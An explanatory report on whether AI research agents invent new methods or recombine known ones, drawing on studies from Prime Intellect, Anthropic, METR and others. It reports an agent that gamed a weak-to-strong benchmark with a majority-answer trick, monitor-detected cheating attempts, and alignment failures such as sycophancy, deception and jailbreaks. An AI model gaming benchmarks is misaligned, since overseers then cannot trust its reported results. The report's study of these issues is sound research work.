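# Do automated AI research agents use methods that human researchers do not know?

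## What is claimed for automated research agents

An automated research agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) with the tools to do experiments. It can write and run code, use powerful processors and keep notes. Someone gives it a goal, and it proposes an idea, codes it, runs the experiment, reads the result and chooses the next step. It repeats this cycle for hours or days with little human help. Much of this work so far is research on AI itself, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory.

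During 2026, several companies reported that their agents had outperformed experienced people on well-defined research problems. Some also said that agents find ideas people would not have considered. Others ran agents for days on similar problems and found hardly anything new. The question is whether the agents use methods that human researchers do not know, or combine, adapt and tune known techniques faster than people can.

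### One turn of the loop

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called *weights*. *Training* changes the weights step by step to improve the model's predictions on example data, and the *optimizer* is the rule that calculates each change from the model's latest errors. The *validation loss* is the model's error on data held back from training, so lower is better. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model, usually on less data and for a narrower purpose. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models or methods.

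One of the working records in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026, shows a complete turn of the loop. The agent, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K3, had to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Its training script used an optimizer called Muon, which adjusts each change to the weights before applying it, so that the change has roughly equal strength in every direction. The change is a matrix whose singular values measure its strength in each direction, and Muon pushes these values towards 1 by applying the polynomial ax + bx³ + cx⁵ several times.

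Kimi K3 calculated that the usual coefficients left the singular values anywhere between 0.68 and 1.13, and proposed finding coefficients that would bring them closer to 1. It first wrote a small simulation of the polynomial alone and ran an automatic search for better values of a, b and c. The first search produced invalid numbers, so the agent limited the intermediate results and searched again. The new coefficients brought the singular values to within 0.001 of 1 in precise arithmetic, and to between 0.984 and 0.996 in the coarser arithmetic common in training. The agent then changed the line in the training script and trained the model. The loss was 3.28895, slightly worse than the 3.28684 with the old coefficients, so Kimi K3 rejected the change and revised its hypothesis.

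How an agent responds to a result like that matters, because part of a gap of 0.002 may be due to chance. Training involves random choices, so two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses. According to Prime Intellect, weaker models abandon a whole family of ideas after one bad run. Stronger ones repeat a borderline test with three different random seeds (the numbers that fix those random choices), and they return to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe has changed.

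Other groups arrange the loop differently. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and then tried to raise its scores on safety benchmarks through repeated trials, which researchers call hill-climbing. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), an Anthropic study, ran nine agents in parallel. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, and a remote server scored their submissions. During development, the team tried prescribing the order of work, from proposal through plan and code to full training, but got worse results than when the agents chose the order. When free to choose, they first tested a doubtful assumption using little compute and ran full training once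 it held.

Automatic search for better models predates AI research agents. The earlier systems mostly made random or evolutionary variations and kept whatever scored well, according to a Fortune (2026) article on *autoresearch*, a research agent by the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy responded to the comparison with these systems by saying that autoresearch is "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments" (an LLM is a large language model). Wen and colleagues give an example of the difference. If a training run collapses because the updates to the weights have grown too large, an evolutionary search registers a bad score and may abandon the whole approach. An agent can read the log, find the cause, correct a setting and run the experiment again.

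That is a difference in what the system can do, but an agent free to rewrite anything may still spend its time on small adjustments. In an earlier experiment on the same training contest, Prime Intellect saw OpenAI's agent Codex get stuck for hours varying the same few hyperparameters, settings a person normally chooses before training starts.

### The makers' words

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had nine agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had closed 23% of it after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. Wen and colleagues write of the agents' methods, "Most ideas are very intuitive and simple, while certain ideas are alien". They then describe five methods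 and call one of them alien, a way of selecting training examples called Overlap Density, but they do not explain why.

Elsewhere they write that agents "could discover ideas that humans would not have considered". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a post for general readers about the same study, describes the agents as "designed to discover ideas that humans might not have considered". This is a statement of purpose, and it would be true even if the agents never found such an idea. The researchers do report that agents succeeded in many directions that they had expected to fail. But they must have considered those directions in order to expect failure, so this is evidence that they misjudged some approaches, not that they had never thought of them.

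In its post, the company also asks how inventive the methods were, and then describes two tests. The agents' best methods were applied to new sets of problems in one and to a full-sized commercial model in the other. Both test whether a method works elsewhere. A textbook technique could pass them, and failing them would not show that a method was unoriginal, so the question of inventiveness stays open.

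"Alien" also has two meanings here. Applied to Overlap Density, it means the opposite of intuitive. Under the heading "Alien science", Anthropic uses it for a possible future in which people can no longer easily verify what the models come up with. Wen and colleagues say that the ideas are still understandable for now, and that understanding and checking them takes far less time than proposing them would have taken.

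Richard Socher, a co-founder of the startup Recursive, makes a more direct claim to novelty. In a conference talk on 1 July, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) said that the company's system had done more than tune hyperparameters and had found "truly interesting novel ideas", giving the example of a scheme for storing short word sequences. The system also wrote GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor, and these beat the best entries on a public leaderboard. Socher added that nobody on the team was a career kernel specialist.

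That remark is good evidence that the staff probably did not give the system the ideas, but it is much weaker evidence that the ideas were new. A team without specialists would struggle to recognise what a specialist would find routine, and the language model inside the system may well have learned from text and code that specialists wrote.

Prime Intellect ran agents on 18 models and came to nearly the opposite view, writing that it was "again surprised by the lack of novelty." No run produced a fundamentally new method, and every ingredient of the winning recipes resembled something in the literature. After an earlier experiment, the company had reported that agents were very good at combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas on their own. For the later runs it cut off internet access, partly because it suspected that agents had relied too heavily on other people's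 entries, but the ideas were still mostly familiar. The company leaves open whether the contest leaves little room for invention or the models have reached a real limit.

Roberta Raileanu, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, also expressed doubt in a talk. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Raileanu said that agents can already make small improvements on the state of the art but do not reliably make conceptual leaps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gain. The comparison covers only one technique so far, and it measures the size of an improvement, so an agent could in principle score badly with a highly original idea.

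### Four claims

Part of this disagreement comes from running together claims that need different evidence:

- **The result is better than people's.** A score can settle this, provided that the comparison is fair and nobody has gamed the test.
- **The method is new.** Nobody had published or used it before. Settling this takes a search of earlier work.
- **Experts would not have proposed it.** Call such a method *esoteric*. Here the evidence has to come from experts, and it matters which ones: the authors of a study, a recruited panel and the specialists in a technique know different things.
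- **Experts cannot follow it.** Such a method is *hard to understand*, and the way to find out is to hand it to experts and see whether they can explain why it works.

When Karpathy, a very good researcher, used autoresearch on his own code, the agent improved on his result with changes that any good researcher could have proposed and easily understood. He had tuned the code, which trains a small chat model, by hand for months. The agent then ran about 700 experiments on it and made it 11% faster, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. Another newsletter, Latent Space, puts the number of useful changes at about twenty. The agent found that a multiplier was missing in the attention mechanism, the part of the model that decides which earlier words matter for the next one. It also corrected several optimizer settings and found that one group of weights had no regularization, a standard way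 to keep weights from growing too large. Karpathy's comment on the missing regularization was "oops", which suggests that he knew the method and had forgotten to apply it.

A method can also be hard to understand even when the principles behind it are already known. In 2025 Quanta Magazine reported on a gravitational-wave detector designed by an optimization program, a much simpler kind of system than a research agent. The physicist Rana Adhikari would have told a student who proposed the design that it was ridiculous, and his team needed months to see why it worked. It worked because an extra ring, three kilometres long, circulated the light before it left the instrument. The theoretical principles that probably explain the design came from Russian physicists decades earlier. Whether the method is new depends on whether "method" means the principle or its use in a detector.

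Some of the public statements conflict less than they seem to, because they make different claims. Chen and colleagues report that their agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This claim is about results, so it is compatible with Prime Intellect's finding that agents rework known ideas. Wen and colleagues claim better results, suggest that a few methods are esoteric and deny that any are yet hard to understand. Even their "alien" ideas need not contradict Prime Intellect, since an odd combination of familiar parts could be "alien" without being "fundamentally new", the phrase Prime Intellect uses. Prime Intellect and Socher disagree more sharply, though they judged different systems on partly different tasks.

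### What depends on the answer

If agents only do what experts would have done eventually, their contribution is speed and low cost, which is still a lot. Anthropic's agents did 800 hours of work in five days at about $22 an hour. But if a field is stuck because it needs a new idea, searching the known ones faster will not help. Anthropic argues that agents might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, by trying very many of them. This would work only if the extra attempts differed from each other. When Anthropic gave its agents no separate starting points, they quickly settled on similar ideas, and Prime Intellect found the same ideas recurring across models from different companies. Additional agents might therefore mostly repeat work that earlier ones had done.

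The other consequence concerns checking, which depends much more on how difficult a method is to understand than on how novel it is. A tangle of familiar tricks might be harder to check than an esoteric idea that a person can read and test in an afternoon. In the Anthropic study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer every time. The resulting score looked like progress on weak-to-strong supervision. The researchers had not predicted the trick, but they could see what the method did, and they disqualified it. If they had been unable to follow the method, they would have had only the high score to judge it by. Wen and colleagues expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if developers reward agents for outcomes alone, and they suggest training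 agents to keep their work legible.

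## How an invention can be told from a recombination

Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three forms of creativity and argues that AI can model all of them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds overlooked possibilities within an established style of thinking, or *conceptual space*. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, which allows ideas that the old style ruled out. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at non-Euclidean geometry. In machine learning, an agent that searches for better coefficients for the Muon optimizer is exploring, and one that adds a known data filter to a known training method is combining.

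*Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes the deepest creativity as thinking something that a person could not have thought before, given the conceptual spaces in their mind. Novelty in this sense is always relative to somebody, because an idea can be new to the person who has it but old to everyone else, or new in one field but routine in another. So a claim that experts would not have proposed a method must specify a *reference group*, the people whose knowledge the method is compared with.

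METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses two more practical scales. It applied them to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT model to a fixed loss in the least time. One scale grades how non-obvious an entry is:

- **Shallow**: a trivial use of a software library, or a tuned hyperparameter.
- **Moderate**: an adaptation that takes expertise in the field, such as a new schedule for how much data the model sees at each step.
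- **Deep**: a novel idea, or a non-obvious application of an idea from elsewhere.
- **Breakthrough**: a new research contribution that others have widely adopted.

The other scale records where the idea came from. An *imported* idea comes directly from a paper or library, an *adapted* one builds on existing work with significant changes, and an *invented* one originated in the contest. By April 2026, the contest had credited four entries partly to agents. METR graded none of them above moderate and counted none as invented.

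Both scales depend heavily on the grader's judgment, and the grader in this case was one person with an AI coding tool. The top grade for depth also depends on what other people do later, so nobody can award it when an idea first appears. METR's examples also show that an idea can count as "invented" even if its parts already existed. One entry that METR calls both deep and invented gives the model information about pairs of neighbouring words by combining a technique from 2017 with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

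### Recombination in human science

METR's practice fits an old view of how people invent. Einstein called his own thinking "combinatory play", and the writer Arthur Koestler thought creative acts came from joining two previously unconnected frames of thought. In one well-documented case from the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that two groups of medical researchers were not reading each other's work. One had linked Raynaud's disorder, which cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, to thick blood. The other knew that fish oil makes blood thinner. Both findings were in print, but hardly anyone was in a position to combine them. Swanson proposed that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's, and later experiments supported the idea.

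A recombination can be new, useful and esoteric, but it cannot supply a part that did not exist before. If all research were recombination, the stock of parts would never grow. Someone had to discover that fish oil thins the blood before anyone could combine that finding with others.

This report calls a method a *recombination* when all its working parts are things that researchers in the field already treat as units, such as an optimizer, a loss function or a way of filtering data, and only their combination is new. Without this restriction the term would be uninformative, because everything is a recombination if one looks closely enough. Every computer program recombines a few dozen basic instructions, and Muon, METR's example of a breakthrough, relies on a much older numerical procedure called the Newton–Schulz iteration.

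According to The Marginalian (2026), Boden held that a truly novel combination requires "a rich store of knowledge" and many different ways of moving around in it. A language model clearly has the knowledge, and researchers have begun to measure whether it can move around in it in many different ways.

### Measuring what researchers would think of

Whether a method is esoteric depends on what people would have done. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) estimated this from publication records. They built a network in which each paper links its authors to the materials and properties it mentions, and simulated random walks through it. A walk starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity, and jumps to a random paper that mentions it. It then moves to a random author or material in that paper, then to another paper by that author or on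 that material, and so on. A step from one author to another imitates a conversation between collaborators, and one from material to material imitates reading. If walks from a property often reach a certain material, some scientist is probably well placed to connect the two.

To test this, the researchers used only papers from before 2001 to predict which of about 100,000 compounds scientists would later report to have one of three energy-related properties. Their predictions were right about twice as often as those of a model trained on the text of abstracts without author information. For COVID-19, between 36% and 38% of the treatments and vaccines they picked entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text model. They also used the network to rank authors by how likely they were to make a discovery. For two of the three energy-related properties, 40% of the 50 highest-ranked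 authors published such a discovery in the following year. What scientists propose evidently depends a good deal on who already knows what, and publication records capture part of that.

Sourati and Evans then reversed the procedure to find hypotheses that scientists would miss. They scored each candidate for scientific plausibility and for its distance from the people who study the property, and combined the two scores using a coefficient β between −1 and 1. Negative values favour hypotheses close to existing experts, while positive values favour distant ones, which the researchers call "alien", a term already used in the title of *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021). As β rose, scientists published fewer of the hypotheses and generally took longer to publish those they did. The estimated quality held up for longer, collapsing only at a β of about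 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.3, the hypotheses were unlikely to occur to scientists but still looked promising. Nobody tested these hypotheses in a laboratory, so the estimates of their quality rely on physical calculations and databases of protein interactions.

### Alien Science Sampling

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to machine learning in *The Alien Space of Science*. The team could not simply reuse the random walks, because machine-learning researchers publish across so many subjects that two steps connect almost any pair of ideas. Instead, the team trained two small models in a procedure called Alien Science Sampling.

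The analysis starts from 16,068 papers on language models. A language model summarises the methods in each paper and splits the summary into short statements, each describing one technique and its purpose. A clustering program groups statements that express the same idea in different words. This leaves 273 groups, or *idea atoms*, and the average paper contains 3.38 of them.

The *coherence model* estimates whether a set of atoms could plausibly belong to one paper. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it learns to predict each atom of a real paper from the others already listed. For a set S of atoms a₁, a₂ and so on, the score is the average log probability:

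C(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The *availability model* estimates whether any group of researchers is well placed to think of the combination. For each author, the team collected all the atoms in that person's papers, hid a random portion, and trained the model to match the hidden atoms to the right author using only the remaining ones. The model therefore could not rely on overlap and had to learn which ideas tend to go together in one person's work. It scores a new combination's similarity to each of 39,791 authors. The combination's availability A(S) is the median score among the few closest authors, so a single unusually versatile researcher cannot make an idea count as available. Unavailability is U(S) = −A(S).

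Finally, the sampler puts both scores on a common scale, written z, and ranks the combinations by

F(S) = (1 − β) · z_C(S) + β · z_U(S)

where β now runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the ranking favours whatever most resembles an ordinary paper, and at 1 whatever is furthest from any group of authors, sensible or not. The team scored all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms at β = 0.7, kept the top 300 and had Claude Opus 4.7 write each one up as a research idea.

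For comparison, they gave Claude the list of atoms 300 separate times and asked each time for a novel and feasible combination. The answers amounted to about 57 distinct ideas, by a measure that discounts overlap. When Claude wrote all 300 in one go and could see its earlier answers, the figure rose to 198, compared with 225 for the sampler. A language model can therefore draw on its knowledge more widely than it does by default, but it needs to see its earlier answers to do so. Agents that work separately, with no record of each other's ideas, don't have this advantage.

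In a harder test, Artiles and colleagues tried to predict which combinations would appear in papers from 2025. They rebuilt the atoms and both models from papers published before 2025, ranked 1,143,135 combinations and checked the top 10,000 against the 2025 papers. Ranking by coherence alone recovered 762 of the 2,424 combinations in those papers, about 36 times as many as chance. In most of the 762, the atoms had appeared together before. Of the 1,411 combinations that were strictly new, coherence alone found 29, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to unavailability (β = 0.4) raised this to 40.

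The improvement is real but small, and 40 of 1,411 is under 3%. Researchers thought of every recovered combination within a year, so the result is better evidence that the combinations are coherent than that they were unavailable to researchers. Some researchers had thought of the team's best example even earlier. It is a way to speed up text generation that rose to first place in the ranking, and it appeared at a 2025 conference with a submission deadline in autumn 2024. Highly ranked ideas that stay unpublished for years and then turn out to work would be better evidence, but Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that this takes time to collect.

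The availability model was also tested on researchers who were not in its training data. Given a researcher's other work, it had to identify a combination of atoms that the person had used separately but never together. It ranked a true match above a false one about two times in three, where guessing would be right half the time. For the papers that researchers later published, it was right about 56% of the time. That accuracy may be enough to guide a search through millions of combinations, but it is far too low to establish that a particular method is esoteric. The score is also based only on publications, and people know more than they publish. Because the procedure can only combine existing atoms, it cannot identify a method that contains a new one.

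### Tests for a single method

Judging whether a single method from one agent is an invention or a recombination requires more direct tests, each of which resolves only part of the question.

The obvious first step is to **trace each part of the method to earlier work**. A precedent shows that the part was already known. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the part is new, since the search may have missed a paper that used different vocabulary or belonged to another field. In one study of safety researchers, 9% of their disagreements about the merits of research proposals arose because one of them did not know of relevant earlier work. In chess, researchers automated part of this check by keeping only the concepts that were expressed better in a program's own games than in human games. Tracing also cannot show whether experts would have proposed the combination. It would find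 precedents for both halves of Swanson's hypothesis but miss that combining them was unusual.

An **ablation** removes one part of a method and measures the result again. Suppose an agent combines two textbook techniques with one strange step, and the whole method closes 80% of the gap between a weak and a strong model. If it still closes 79% without the strange step, then the step that looked like an invention contributed almost nothing. If neither of two techniques helps alone but both together help a lot, the discovery is the combination. Removing parts one at a time can mislead, because when two parts do the same job, taking out either one changes nothing and both look useless. Ablations can help show which parts are worth tracing to their origins, but not whether those parts are new.

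**Restricting what the agent could have read** helps to distinguish methods it worked out from methods it remembered. Cutting off the internet, as Prime Intellect did, stops an agent from looking up other people's entries during the run, but it can still draw on the literature in its training data. A stricter test is whether a model with an early *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends, can arrive at a method that people published later. Success would show that the model discovered the method independently rather than copying the published version, but not that the idea was esoteric, because people thought of it too. The test also requires confidence about what the model has seen, because ideas circulate in talks, drafts and code before they appear in a paper. To check whether a model has seen a paper, a reader commenting on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*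 suggests giving it only the title and authors and asking for as many details as it can recall. Because a title gives a lot away, the reader proposes comparing the answers with the guesses of a model that is certainly too old to have read the paper.

The most direct evidence for an esoteric method comes from giving a panel of experts the same problem as the agent, recording their proposals and checking whether the agent's method is among them. The experts have to make their proposals before they see the agent's method, because many good ideas look obvious once someone has explained them.

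How much this proves depends on the size of the panel. Say that a share p of all experts in the field would propose the method if asked. The probability that none of n independently chosen experts proposes it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With four experts, the bound is 53%, so even if none of them mentions the method, more than half of the field might have proposed it. With 28, the number of researchers whose ideas Chen and colleagues compared with those of their agents, the bound is about 10%. In a field of 500 specialists, up to about 50 might still have thought of the method. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 experts.

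These figures assume the best case, in which the researchers are independent. Colleagues from one laboratory read the same papers, so 28 of them might count for no more than a far smaller number of independent researchers. The result also depends on how much time the researchers have, because a person who names three ideas in an afternoon may think of a fourth the next week. Someone must also decide how similar two proposals have to be to count as the same method, and a strict rule makes almost any method look esoteric.

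Random or Bayesian search can serve as a control for how much an agent's reasoning contributed to a discovery. Bayesian search builds a statistical model of the trials so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. If either search finds the same improvement with the same computing budget, the agent's reasoning added little, and much of the credit belongs to whoever decided which settings to vary. Artiles and colleagues included such a control by drawing sets of three atoms at random and having Claude write them up in the same way. Human raters gave these ideas an average of 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for both the sampler and Claude's own choices. With only ten ideas per method, the gap could be chance. The small gap suggests that a capable writer can make almost any combination sound reasonable, and that ratings of written ideas are a poor measure of how well someone chose them.

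This control only works where one can list the options beforehand, which isn't possible for an agent that may rewrite all of its code. A blind search can also find something that no expert would have proposed, as the optimization program behind the gravitational-wave detector did. The control therefore helps show how the system found a method, while the reference group helps show whether people already knew it.

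**Transfer to new data** is the last test and has the least to do with novelty. It weeds out false discoveries. After hundreds of trials on one benchmark, an agent may settle on a peculiar rule that fits the benchmark's quirks and can look very original. If the gain disappears on other data, the rule is not a discovery and does not need to be classified as an invention or a recombination.

### Language models as judges

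Panels of experts are slow and expensive, so many studies ask a language model to rate the novelty or quality of research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well such ratings match those of experienced researchers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them, four to each proposal. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the same researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. A model has to identify the proposal that the researcher preferred.

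Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The models the team tested agreed about 41% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only the best model, Claude Fable 5, did better than chance, and only narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents. Being good at carrying out tasks does not seem to make a model good at judging proposals.

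Two of the causes matter for novelty ratings in general. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were told not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

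The human judgments used for comparison are uncertain. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs that the team selected because somebody felt strongly about them. About a fifth of the disagreements arose because people weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and no judge can weigh these in a way that is right for everyone. A reader of the online version of *TASTE* objected that the experts seemed to have only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models could not search the web. The experts and the models might both do better under other conditions.

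Models look much stronger on other tasks. In a study by Artiles and colleagues, GPT-5.5 compared pairs of finished research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The study covered only ten pairs of reports. Finished reports also contain results, which give a judge more evidence than a plan does. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and let them design a series of experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power. The models in this test could use the results of each experiment to correct their expectations before designing the next one. A judge that rates a proposal on paper has no results to learn from, and novelty scores are usually based on such ratings.

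An inaccurate judge makes a large difference look small, even when it has no bias. If experts would prefer an agent's ideas to human ones in 80% of pairs, and the judge matches the experts 60% of the time, with random errors, it would prefer the agent's ideas in only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of pairs. More comparisons can make up for random errors but not for a consistent preference, and model judges have one. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 recent models. The effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the findings, but judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger. A model that rates ideas from its own family against ideas from people is therefore unreliable for deciding which are more original.

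A safer use of a language model is to have it look for precedents. If it names a paper that contains the method, a person can check the paper without relying on the model's judgment of research. Queen and Zou found that two recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely made up references, a common failure in 2023. If the model finds nothing, the method may be new or the search may have been poor, and asking the model for a score from one to ten does not show which.

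## Where the agents' ideas come from

In an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents proposed 1,601 methods for fixing known faults in language models. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short description of its method that cited at least five earlier works. These citations make the methods easier to trace to their sources, so the study is an unusually full record of where research agents get their ideas.

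### From a paper to a training run

The agents worked on ten *alignment failures*, ways a model behaves differently from how people want it to. One is *sycophancy*, giving up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Others include deception, power seeking and giving in to *jailbreaks*, harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. For each failure, the researchers chose a small target model that clearly had it and three to five benchmarks that measured it.

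On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method had closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If any benchmark did not improve at all, the score was zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

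A run began with four "librarian" agents, which searched the web and read papers. One covered general methods of safety training, one covered methods for the failure being studied, one covered that failure's causes and how to measure it, and one covered recent work in related areas. They wrote a short recipe for each method they found, with the main idea, when it should help, and the steps and settings needed to reproduce it.

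Five research agents then read this survey, searched the web again and ranked a few candidate methods. Each wrote up its first choice, trained the target model after a monitoring model approved the code, and posted the score and code to a shared forum. A leaderboard ranked everything tried so far, so each agent could build on what was working for the others. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The rules banned training data taken from the benchmarks or from any stronger model, so the agents could not train the target to imitate Claude. Another monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of cases, none of which became a reported winner.

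Agents could add to the survey during the run. One agent working on sycophancy added an entry that drew on two recent papers and a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. All three dealt with a different problem, how to teach a model something new without making it forget what it already knows. They used a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns to match a copy of itself.

The agent turned this into a recipe against sycophancy. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets a plain question. The student, the copy in training, gets the same question with pressure from the user added, such as a mistaken opinion. The student answers, and the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next word w. It then adjusts the student to reduce

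Σ p_student(w | question with pressure) · log [ p_student(w | question with pressure) / p_teacher(w | question) ]

This sum is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two copies agree, so the student learns to answer as if the user had applied no pressure. Some training pairs contain no pressure, which helps preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

Of the methods the agents proposed for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote in the first version of their report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that these methods followed a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and colleagues on reducing sycophancy with simple synthetic data. The revised version says that the methods build on that paper, which is more accurate because the 2023 paper used examples filled in from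 templates, while the agents took the training answers from the target model. This difference makes the idea adapted rather than imported on METR's scale of origins.

The winning method also added *activation steering*, which shifts the teacher model's internal signals away from a direction associated with sycophancy while it generates text. The student model then learned from the steered teacher. According to Anthropic, the standard way to get cleaner answers from a model is to prompt it for them. But steering was also a known technique, so the winning method is a recombination of existing ones.

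The researchers also repeated the search with some techniques banned to test which ones mattered. When agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, with any data they liked, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation with a KL term raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. These figures are rough because each condition was run only once, but they suggest that a borrowed training objective produced most of the improvement and that steering contributed much of the rest.

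### What 1,601 proposals looked like

The agents also relied on established methods for the other failures. On power seeking, 95% of proposals used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Most of these used a version called DPO, published in 2023. On jailbreaks, agents combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 technique that edits the internal direction associated with refusing a request. On seven of the ten failures, a single type of training accounted for at least 88% of the proposals.

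Of the 1,601 methods in the whole study, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method of training a model to imitate example answers. Another 28% used preference optimization and 14% used self-distillation. Only two used reinforcement learning, which is hard to do in half an hour on one processor. About half of the methods trained on the same mix of templated examples, a public dataset and text generated by the target model.

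These categories are broad, however. Two fine-tuning methods can build their data in very different ways, and one of those ways could be original. Chen and colleagues also measured diversity using finer families of methods, but a Claude model had compiled the list of families from the literature, so even a method unlike anything published would have been placed in an existing family. The figures show that the agents kept to familiar types of training, but the agents may still have done something new within those types.

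The agents switched from one established method to another when working on jailbreaks and on a failure in which models hide their uncertainty. They began with supervised fine-tuning and moved to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better.

To find out what the agents depended on, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with parts of the setup removed and compared the best scores after 150 methods:

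| Internet | Literature survey | Shared forum | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

The score was about six points lower without the forum. Among the runs without internet access, removing the survey lowered the score by nearly nine points. Removing only internet access raised the score by six points. There is no obvious reason web access would do that much harm, and the difference is as large as the forum's apparent benefit. Each row in the table is a single run, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps between rows, so ranking these resources by importance is little more than a guess.

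The agents in the last row had no survey and no internet, so they could rely only on what Claude had learned in training and on each other's results. They still came within three points of the full setup. Claude had presumably absorbed much of the relevant literature, so the survey was probably not the agents' only access to it, though it may have put that knowledge in a convenient form.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

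To get human ideas for comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They chose the failure they felt most confident about and had up to eight hours to work out each idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write the proposal, but they had to come up with the concept themselves. The 30 ideas covered seven failures, with seven ideas for jailbreaks but only one for power seeking. The team then implemented each idea and trained the target model with three random seeds.

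The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the final scores were 67% for the agents and 10% for the researchers, and on sycophancy they were 26% and 12%. Every human idea for social bias and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) scored zero.

The researchers faced a much harder task, because they never saw a result. The best human proposal for deception describes its settings as "starting values to tune", but its author had no chance to tune them. The scoring rule made this worse, because an idea that improved two benchmarks and missed the third got zero. An agent could see which benchmark had failed and repair the method in the next round, but a researcher could not. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison and add that researchers at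 leading AI companies might have done better.

One of the published comparisons further overstates the agents' advantage. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six human ideas. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human idea.

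The number of attempts matters too. The agents' figure for each failure is the highest of roughly 150 scores, and every score contains some luck. A short calculation gives a sense of how much this could matter. The benchmarks have about 200 questions each. Suppose that the original model gets half of them right and a trained model gets 75%, so that the method has closed 50% of the gap. The standard error of the trained model's score is

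√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

Because c divides by the remaining gap of 0.5, the error in c is twice as large, about 6.1 points. Combining three such benchmarks reduces it to 6.1/√3, or about 3.5 points. If 150 methods are all exactly this good and their errors are independent, the luckiest will on average land about 2.65 standard errors above the true value. The winner will then appear to close

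50 + 2.65 × 3.5 ≈ 59%

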